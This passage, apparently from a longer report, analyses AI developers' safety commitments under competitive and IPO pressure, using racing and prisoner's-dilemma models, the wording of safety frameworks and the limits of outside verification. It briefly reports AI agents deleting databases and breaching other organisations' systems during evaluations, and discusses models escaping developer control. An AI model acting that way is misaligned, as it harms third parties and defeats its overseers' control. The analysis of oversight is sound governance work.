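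OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff on 3 December how the company's planned IPO would affect their work, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). He said the company's main measure is now "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that arrives sooner, and that staff should plan around six months instead of two years. He also told them to resist pressures that get in the way of OpenAI's mission, and promised to keep safety and security in everything the company does. The shorter horizon may still work against restrictions, because a customer who leaves over too many approval prompts reduces revenue within weeks, whereas an accident that a restriction would have prevented may be years away or may never happen.

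Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, almost all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times the company's latest quarterly revenue. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before its IPO, so it could survive a bad year, but it cannot meet commitments of this size in the long run without much more revenue.

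Anthropic's shareholders, however, have little power to demand looser restrictions. The company's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

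But voting rights do not protect a company from its rivals. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI commentator's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to competitors if this fails. Founders who believe this have a reason to hurry even without pressure from shareholders.

### The race to be first

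*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument about racing into mathematical form. The paper long predates commercial coding agents and is about a race to build the first very powerful AI. In its model, *n* teams compete. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

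Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers receive 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of seeing a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an additional risk ε of disaster. The team stops reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that formula gives 1 or more, the team chooses complete safety. A larger μ makes the outcome safer because natural differences in capability then matter more than what a team can gain by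 reducing safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Every team's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

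More competitors make the race more dangerous in all three rows, but the model has one exception. When teams know only their own capability and μ is large, adding teams reduces the risk, from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five at μ = 10. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Knowledge of capabilities also increases the danger. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. In the model, ignorance is always safest, and private knowledge is usually safer than public knowledge, although that order can reverse when both enmity and μ are low. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. With five ignorant teams and μ = 2, halving enmity (*e*) lowers it from 60% to 20%.

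This finding is a weaker objection to transparency from AI companies than it first appears, because it concerns only knowledge of what rivals can build, and the model gives nobody a way to penalise a team for cutting precautions. An outside evaluator might make a race worse by publishing only capability scores, but could make a promise of restraint more credible by checking safety practices. Developers already publish benchmark scores with most major releases, so they know far more about one another's capabilities than about one another's precautions.

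The percentages do not apply to coding agents. The model has one race and one winner, whereas several companies sell coding agents at once and a customer can switch back the next month. When a coding agent deletes a database, it usually harms one customer rather than the whole world. The incentive does carry over, however. If a company can gain a large competitive advantage by reducing safety slightly, it has a reason to do so even if it would prefer that nobody did.

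### A promise that costs money

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, sell similar agents, and both have promised to restrict them. Each can keep its promise or quietly loosen its restrictions. The table shows their profits under each combination of choices, with Alder's first.

| | Birch restricts | Birch loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Alder restricts | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| Alder loosens | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

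If Birch restricts, Alder earns 8 by loosening and 6 by restricting. If Birch loosens, Alder earns 4 by loosening and 2 by restricting. Loosening pays better whatever Birch does, and Birch faces the same payoffs. Both therefore loosen and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had restricted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) discusses five conditions that make cooperation more likely: high trust, shared upside, shared downside, low exposure and low advantage. Four of them correspond to numbers in the table. The shared upside is the 6 that each company earns when both restrict, and the shared downside is the 4 that each earns when both loosen. Exposure is the risk of earning only 2 by restricting alone, and advantage is the 8 that a company can earn by loosening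 alone. The fifth condition, trust, is a company's confidence that the other will restrict.

With these payoffs, trust alone gives Alder no reason to restrict, because even if it is certain that Birch will keep its promise, it earns 8 by loosening and 6 by restricting. Suppose customers become more cautious and loosening alone earns only 5. Alder should then restrict if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that Birch will do the same. If restricting alone also earns 3 instead of 2, a chance of more than one half is enough.

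Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting mistaken beliefs that make cooperation harder, such as an unwarranted focus on relative gains. A company that cares only about its lead over its rival will like earning a profit of 8 while the rival earns 2, but will see no difference between both earning 6 and both earning 4. A company that cares about its own profit can gain from an agreement that raises both from 4 to 6.

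Now suppose a company caught loosening pays a penalty *F*, and outsiders catch it with probability *p*. Loosening then costs *pF* on average. It brings an extra profit of 2 whatever the rival does, so restricting is the better choice only if *pF* is greater than 2. Outsiders must therefore catch more than 40% of violations if the penalty is 5, and more than 10% if it is 20. If the penalty is below 2, loosening is more profitable even when outsiders catch every violation.

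As competition intensifies, checks that were adequate when competition was weaker can become inadequate even if no one weakens them. If a developer that loosens restrictions alone earns 10 instead of 8, the temptation to loosen doubles to 4. With a penalty of 5, outsiders must then catch more than 80% of violations to make restriction the better choice whatever the rival does.

If outsiders also wrongly penalise a company that kept its promise, with probability *r*, the condition becomes (*p* − *r*)*F* > 2. When the penalty is 5, an inspector who accuses 10% of honest companies must catch more than 50% of violations, rather than the more than 40% required without false accusations. Even perfect inspection has no effect on profit if there is no penalty. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly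 said that outside testers can find flaws but cannot change companies' conduct without other measures, such as a duty to fix what they find.

The example leaves out people who would keep a promise at a loss because they think it is right. Breaking it would bother them even if no one else found out. Some executives may well be like this, but customers and governments cannot easily tell them apart from executives who only claim to be.

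### Where the penalties come from

Buyers are probably the strongest counterweight to competitive pressure on the restrictions they can see. More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Companies of this size usually have security departments that can refuse a product or insist on stricter settings. Anthropic initially made auto mode opt-in for Enterprise customers, which suggests that it expected some of them to want a say. Friar has said that OpenAI would hold back a model it considered too powerful to release, and that it must be able to promise this in person to customers, regulators and governments.

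A buyer can read an agent's default settings and test its sandbox, so they are fairly likely to detect problems with them. But they have almost no way to check how carefully a developer trains a model or what it allows inside its own offices. Buyers also mainly want to protect themselves, so they may insist that an agent never touch their production database but care much less about its effects on strangers.

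Liability could cover harm to strangers, but how strongly it would deter developers is uncertain. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy organisations accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. According to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), the company's prospectus warns that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. A catastrophe too large to insure may also be too large for the developer to pay for, which would weaken the deterrent. If Alder's entire worth is 8, a court cannot make it pay 20, so the chance of detection must exceed 25% to deter it, however large the damage.

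Much of the damage to one AI company's reputation also falls on its rivals. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them. Each company therefore has a stronger interest in its rivals' restraint than in its own. Suppose each company that loosens its restrictions adds an expected loss of 1 for both Alder and Birch. A company still does better by loosening, getting 7 instead of 6 if its rival restricts and 2 instead of 1 if its rival loosens. Both companies now end up with 2 instead of 6, because neither takes into account the loss it imposes on the other.

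Developers do sometimes give up revenue for safety. Observer reports that Anthropic sells two variants of its latest model but offers one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations. Axios reports that OpenAI released Astra with safeguards it knew would annoy some paying users. OpenAI also paused training in 2026 while trying to catch up with Anthropic. These decisions are better evidence of restraint than any statement, because the companies gave something up. They do not prove that the companies acted against their commercial interests, since a serious accident shortly before a share offering would also be expensive.

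### Calls for a joint slowdown

A company in Alder's position has a good reason to ask for a joint agreement even if it would not adopt restrictions on its own. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Moran reports that Amodei argued an extra year or two for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

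Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept the evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had already used a similar argument to defend removing a commitment to pause from the company's safety framework. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, he told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" and argued that a company pausing alone would not make the world safer.

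Kaplan's argument is about safety as well as profit. If a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its customers, the world may be no safer. But the argument is weaker for agent restrictions than for a pause. A developer that keeps its agents in a sandbox protects its own users immediately, whatever its rivals do, and can keep developing better models.

A company gives up very little by endorsing a joint slowdown before one exists. A company that sincerely fears a disaster would sign a letter calling for a slowdown, and so would one that merely prefers a payoff of 6 to a payoff of 4 and expects the agreement to fail. They would act differently only once an agreement required them to give something up and others could check whether they had.

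Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has implied that no industry-wide slowdown is necessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model. On this view, each developer can judge for itself when to wait, and the dilemma between Alder and Birch describes the industry poorly. A company that would lose heavily from its own accidents may restrict agent access without any agreement. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of the damage from a careless release falls on the company responsible. If most of it falls on others, one company's decision to delay for its own reasons does not guarantee that other companies will delay too.

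## How the wording of commitments lets companies change course

A company that no longer wants to keep a safety promise rarely has to break it openly. The promise may not cover the model in question, an exception may apply, or a rival's conduct may release the company from it. The company may also rewrite the promise. The published commitments leave room for all of these, sometimes in a subordinate clause or a footnote.

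### Which models a promise covers

According to the text OpenAI published, the 2023 White House commitments about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as examples of that frontier.

The word "current" could refer to July 2023 or to the time of each new model's release. On the first reading, the promises cover practically every leading model since then. On the second, they cover a new model only when it outperforms everything already on the market, so a company whose model came second could skip the red-teaming. The list of named models favours the first reading, but the text doesn't rule out the second.

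The word "overall" could also exempt some capable models. A model that specialises in breaking into computer systems might far outdo GPT-4 at that task and still be weaker overall. The companies also promised red-teaming and public reports only for public releases, so these promises don't cover a powerful model that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) closes part of this gap for Anthropic by requiring a published risk report on any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

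### Exceptions that the company applies itself

The signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments promised to be open about how they carry out those commitments. The copy archived by AGORA contains exceptions for when openness would increase the danger, and for when it would reveal sensitive business information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

Some exception is sensible, because a full account of what a model knows about pathogens could help someone make a weapon, and a full description of a company's defences could help a thief. Under the commercial exception, however, the company itself decides how sensitive the information is and how much the public would gain from it, and outsiders who have not seen the information cannot check either judgement. The signatories agreed to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate".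 Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted this limit on transparency when the companies signed.

The commercial exception applies to openness about all the main Seoul promises, including the promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. That promise has no commercial exception of its own. A company could therefore decide that its strict duty to stop does not apply, and have a reason not to publish the evidence behind the decision.

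Meta went further in its February 2025 framework, promising to protect its most dangerous models against hacking and theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". This exception limits the protection itself, not only what the public learns about it. The promise is weakest for the most expensive precautions, because a company can argue that they are not commercially practicable.

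### Conditions on rivals

Google DeepMind published a version of its Frontier Safety Framework in the same month and argued that some precautions lose much of their value to society unless developers apply them broadly. The company wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

OpenAI released its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company reserved the option to adjust its requirements if another provider released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not increase. Anthropic included a similar condition in footnote 17 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), writing that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

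| Framework | What other developers would have to do | What the company could then do | Limits in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Decline to adopt its own | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Overall risk must not increase |
| Anthropic version 2.2, May 2025 | Pass a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |

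Some of these conditions were easier for outsiders to recognise than others. A release is public, although people may disagree about whether the safeguards are comparable. Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold, which outsiders can hardly check because the rival's model is unreleased. Google DeepMind could act without any new event, as long as other companies had not adopted similar rules.

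OpenAI's limit may rule out very little, even though it looks strict. Once a dangerous model without safeguards is on the market, anyone who wants to misuse such a model can use that one. OpenAI could then loosen its own safeguards and say, perhaps truthfully, that overall risk had hardly changed.

The Seoul commitments, which all three developers support, let each company define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or "other relevant risk factors". They contain no exception for careless rivals, but a company could define its threshold by the risk it adds to what its rivals already cause. It could then release more dangerous models without crossing that threshold as its rivals became more reckless.

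### Revision by the company

A company can revise a framework it wrote itself. The Seoul signatories stated that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and promised to publish any changes and the reasons for them. OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its policy.

Some revisions remove a risk from a company's safety framework. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does include harmful manipulation, so readers need both documents to know what OpenAI promises about it.

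Companies make other revisions shortly before a promise falls due. Anthropic's policy uses AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. In 2023, the company promised to define level four by the time it reached level three. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, and activated its level-three safeguards that May. Version 2.2, effective 14 May, narrowed the level-three security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, people who can get access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model barely affected the risk of weapons misuse, which came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. The argument may well be right, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because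 it understood the risk better or because it wanted to be able to meet it.

Revisions can also make a promise stricter. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for strengthening OpenAI's safeguards. The company's models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation, and early evidence suggested that the coming Astra model might reach the Preparedness Framework's critical level for cyber capability. On the day that paper was published, 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI had made a new form of monitoring, which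 takes about 20% more computation, mandatory for its most capable training runs. The rewrite will determine what happens to the April 2025 clause on rivals.

A framework that nobody could change would have prevented these improvements too. A company could instead let itself tighten its rules immediately but loosen them only after a notice period. Anthropic's policy uses the same procedure for both. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to update the public text before a change took effect. Version 3.0 also lets Anthropic publish the update on the day the change takes effect, and Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect.

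### What Anthropic had promised about pausing

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the corresponding safety procedures. Scaling meant making models more capable through more computation or better algorithms. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

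In a footnote to the first version, Anthropic also said it would ignore other companies' language models when deciding which safety level a model needed. The fact that those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom.

By May 2025, the policy described the steps in more detail. If Anthropic could not yet provide the level-three safeguards a model needed, it would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance. If these failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would not train an equally or more capable model in the meantime: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Anthropic would also treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently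 far below it. The footnote on lowering safeguards because of rivals appeared two pages after the promise to pause.

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

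Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most clearly from its own plan on AI that could automate the work of large research teams. It recommends that a developer of such a system make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan mostly lists work it will do: ambitious security projects, central records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports. An outsider could confirm that Anthropic had done all of this and still not know whether it had contained the danger. For less advanced biological and chemical risks, Anthropic does expect to meet its industry recommendation continuously, but it does not guarantee this.

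Anthropic still commits to delay in some circumstances, described in an appendix on competitors. The commitment covers only "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The last two rows of the table follow from the conditions in the first two.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it commits to do |
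|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
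| At least one of these competitors cannot make such an argument | No commitment to delay |
| Too little evidence to say | Use its best judgement |

One careless competitor is therefore enough to remove Anthropic's duty to delay. Version 2.2 also required the company to add safeguards if it was unsure about its own model, whereas under version 3.0 it has no definite duty to wait if it is unsure about its competitors.

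Anthropic requires itself to compare its competitors' models and precautions with its own if it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to that risk. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that justification plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

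Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July and the latest in METR's list of versions, keeps the same commitments but changes when they begin. A model now counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Steady or slowing progress does not meet the second test, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define. Under these tests, AI could do a large share of Anthropic's research without triggering any commitment to delay.

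In version 3.1, after readers had asked for clarity, Anthropic also added that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even where the appendix does not require it. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes the addition as a clarification that does not significantly change the substance. That seems right, since any company is already free to pause, and the 2023 commitment mattered because it made pausing an obligation.

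### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change, including ambiguous thresholds and a shift in government priorities. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic also said that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States.

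The remaining reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more advanced models. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which judged its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and expected that meeting it would require help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that doing so would have defeated the policy's purpose.

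These are good reasons for rewriting the safeguards, but they do not by themselves explain why Anthropic had to drop the promise to pause. Under the 2023 text, a company that could not meet a safety requirement had to pause. The earlier policy also dealt with ambiguity by assuming the worse case. Anthropic could therefore have kept its promise by pausing, whatever RAND's standard required, but it might then have fallen behind its competitors.

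Anthropic's justification therefore has to depend mostly on the argument about competitors, which the introduction to version 3.0 puts first. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

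### A broken promise or a revised one

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. He says that some conclude no AI developer's safety promises are worth anything, and that many now expect Anthropic to make an effort only as long as it does not interfere much with business. He also asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

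In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) defended the change on the day of its release. He works at Anthropic but wrote in his own name. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

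Both sides can cite the text of the commitment. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changes and published the result, so it is hard to argue that it literally broke its commitment. But a promise to pause is useful mainly because it would hold when pausing is expensive. Anthropic avoided a breach by removing the promise before that moment came, but this also meant that nobody would find out whether the promise would have held.

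The announcement partly supports the critics. Anthropic says that having to meet the old policy's level-three standard forced it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous content. In version 3.0, much of this pressure is supposed to come from a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a list of targets that Anthropic grades itself on. It describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to lower the targets merely because it cannot reach them. Such targets may motivate staff, but missing one does not stop a release.

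In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it will not keep. But they worry that other developers will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Would stopping alone make things worse?

Anthropic gives the best defence of clauses about rivals: a careful developer who stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. An unconditional promise to pause could therefore increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

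For this to be true, the rivals must be willing to continue, able to catch up during the pause, and less careful than the company that stops. The company must also do more good by staying in the field than its own models do harm. Short pauses seem to pass this test easily. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, without waiting for an agreement with its competitors. This is weak evidence about a year-long pause, which could make a company lose its position.

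The defence also works better for some dangers than for others. Suppose three developers each have a model that carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the danger is that a terrorist will use whichever unguarded model is available, the risks may overlap completely. The total is then 10% whether one company releases its model or all three do, and a company that stops alone does not reduce it. If the danger is that each model might independently escape its developer's control, the total risk is 19% with two releases and 27.1% with three. The third company adds 8.1 percentage points, almost as much as if it had been the only one to release a model, so its rivals' releases do little to excuse its own.

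Breaches like the one at Hugging Face are closer to the independent case. When a company's agent breaks into someone's systems, it does the same damage whether or not a competitor's agent might have done the same elsewhere. Axios reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. These breaches added to the harm. A clause about rivals might reasonably cover safeguards against weapons misuse but not the controls on a company's own agents. The conditions in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks do not appear to make this distinction.

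Even where the risks overlap, every company can use the argument at once to justify continuing. Each of the three developers can correctly say that stopping alone would leave the risk at 10%. If each expects the others to continue, all three will continue, even though they could remove the risk by stopping together, much as in the example of Alder and Birch.

Those expectations are very hard to check. Outsiders mostly can't see a competitor's unreleased models, security or willingness to pause, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to believe the worst about its competitors. Anthropic acknowledges part of this difficulty in its appendix on competitors, writing that in many cases "we will not have enough information to determine that the relevant scenario ...".

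Conditional promises can nevertheless help companies cooperate. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors if all of them are careful gives each of them some reason to be careful. An unconditional promise would not give them that reason, but it would protect the public even if competitors are careless, as long as the company sticks to it under pressure. A conditional promise takes less courage to keep, but it can work only if developers show one another convincing evidence of their precautions. Anthropic's policy therefore calls for demonstrations that others can read and, in the long run, for third parties to judge every leading developer's safety case.

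## What outsiders can and cannot see of a company's conduct

To convince its rivals that it is being careful, a developer has to show them something they can check. How much it can show depends on what it has promised. Anyone can confirm that a company has published a safety framework, but few outsiders can tell how well it protects its model weights.

### Four kinds of commitment

Promises to publish are the easiest to check. The Seoul signatories each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, so anyone could check that month whether a company had published one and whether it included what the company had promised. But a framework consists mostly of further promises, and outsiders need other evidence to tell whether the company keeps them.

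When a company promises to carry out a process, such as red-teaming, the only evidence is usually its own account, often a few pages published alongside a new model. The account may include some results, but readers cannot see how hard the testers tried or what the company left out. Outsiders can see more when they take part. In the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, so METR can vouch for that part of the process.

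Other commitments cover matters inside the company, such as the security of model weights, the share of computing power spent on safety research, or the restrictions on agents used in-house. Checking these requires inside access, which also limits any project that scores companies on weight security. Anyone can install Claude Code and see within minutes which actions it takes without asking permission, but no such test could have shown outsiders that, until the summer of 2026, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all the training and test runs in which models used tools. OpenAI revealed this itself in August, when it announced broader monitoring.

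Outsiders sometimes learn about a company's internal practices through leaks. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026) ("OpenAI, warned for years by its own employees") relays a Reuters report in which five unnamed people said that staff had raised concerns with OpenAI's executives and board about overly broad access to internal documents and weak checks on some software tools. OpenAI answered that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems, and that the shared code repository does not contain its model weights. These accounts could both be true, since a company can restrict access to its weights even if too many employees can read its documents. Outsiders cannot tell from them how secure the weights are.

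A promise about a future condition cannot be tested until the condition arises. OpenAI promises to respond, including by slowing or stopping, whenever it finds that going ahead "would pose an unacceptable safety risk". Until then, a company that means this promise behaves the same as one that does not. Because OpenAI itself decides whether a risk is unacceptable, outsiders may not know when the condition has been met.

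The Seoul commitments include all four kinds of promise, from publishing a framework to holding back a model that is too dangerous. When a company publishes its framework on time, outsiders can see only that it has kept the easiest of these promises.

### The promise of 20% of compute

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this problem over the next four years. Although the promise included a specific number, outsiders could not check it because only OpenAI knew how much computing power it had and who was using it.

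Doubts became public in May 2024, when the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Outsiders learned of the problem only after more than ten months, from people who had left or who spoke anonymously, and they still had no figures for how much compute the team had received.

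Even an inspector with full access would have struggled to judge whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, because of how it was worded. The 20% applied to computing power secured by July 2023, and the announcement set no yearly schedule. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and used 1,000 units over the four years. It could have kept the promise with 20 units, or 2% of what it used, and left nearly all of them to the final year. The 2024 reports are therefore good evidence that the team received far less than its members expected, but weaker evidence of a literal breach, because three of the four years remained. But a company that planned to catch up later would be unlikely to dissolve the team.

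OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has since given a different figure. He told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that improving alignment now takes a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's total computing power, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That may well be more computing power than OpenAI promised in 2023, since the company has grown enormously. But again, only OpenAI can calculate the share. It also depends on what OpenAI counts as alignment, since some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and a better product.

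### What a claim or an audit is worth

Suppose 1,000 companies have each promised to restrict the agents they use in-house, and 700 of them keep the promise. An outsider who knows only this should be 70% confident that any one company is keeping its promise.

Of the companies that keep the promise, 60% publish a claim that they comply, compared with 30% of those that break it. Separately, suppose an auditor examines all 1,000 companies and passes 95% of those that comply and 10% of those that don't.

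| What the outsider learns | Companies keeping the promise | Companies breaking it | Chance that the promise is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company claims to comply | 420 | 90 | 82% |
| The company publishes nothing | 280 | 210 | 57% |
| The company passes the audit | 665 | 30 | 96% |
| The company fails the audit | 35 | 270 | 11% |

A claim raises the outsider's confidence from 70% to 82%, and silence lowers it to 57%. Both shifts are small because honest companies are only twice as likely as other companies to make the claim. Honest companies are 9.5 times as likely as others to pass the audit, so a pass leaves little doubt and a failure nearly reverses the outsider's opinion.

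A claim of compliance becomes even less useful if nearly every company makes one. If 95% of compliant companies and 90% of noncompliant ones publish a claim, reading one raises confidence that a company complies only from 70% to 71%. Something like this may happen once customers or governments expect a safety statement with every new model.

An audit also loses much of its value if the auditor cannot look everywhere. Suppose half of the companies that break the promise do so in a part of the business that the auditor is not allowed to examine, and therefore pass as often as honest companies do. Even if the auditor is just as skilled and honest as before, a pass then raises confidence only to 81%, slightly less than the company's own claim did. When a company announces that it has passed an outside review, readers therefore need to know what the reviewers were allowed to examine.

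The audit's scope also affects whether keeping the promise is in a company's interest. In the example of Alder and Birch, each company gained 2 by secretly loosening its restrictions. The full audit fails 90% of violators and wrongly fails 5% of honest companies, so violating raises the chance of failing by 85 percentage points. A penalty of about 2.4 for failing (2 / 0.85) is therefore enough to make restricting the better choice. If half of the violators are out of the auditor's reach, violating raises the chance of failing by only 42.5 points on average, and the penalty has to be about 4.7 (2 / 0.425).

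### How soon outsiders learned of the agent incidents

In 2026, agents from three developers got into other organisations' computer systems during the developers' tests. These incidents give a rough idea of how long a failure inside a company can stay hidden.

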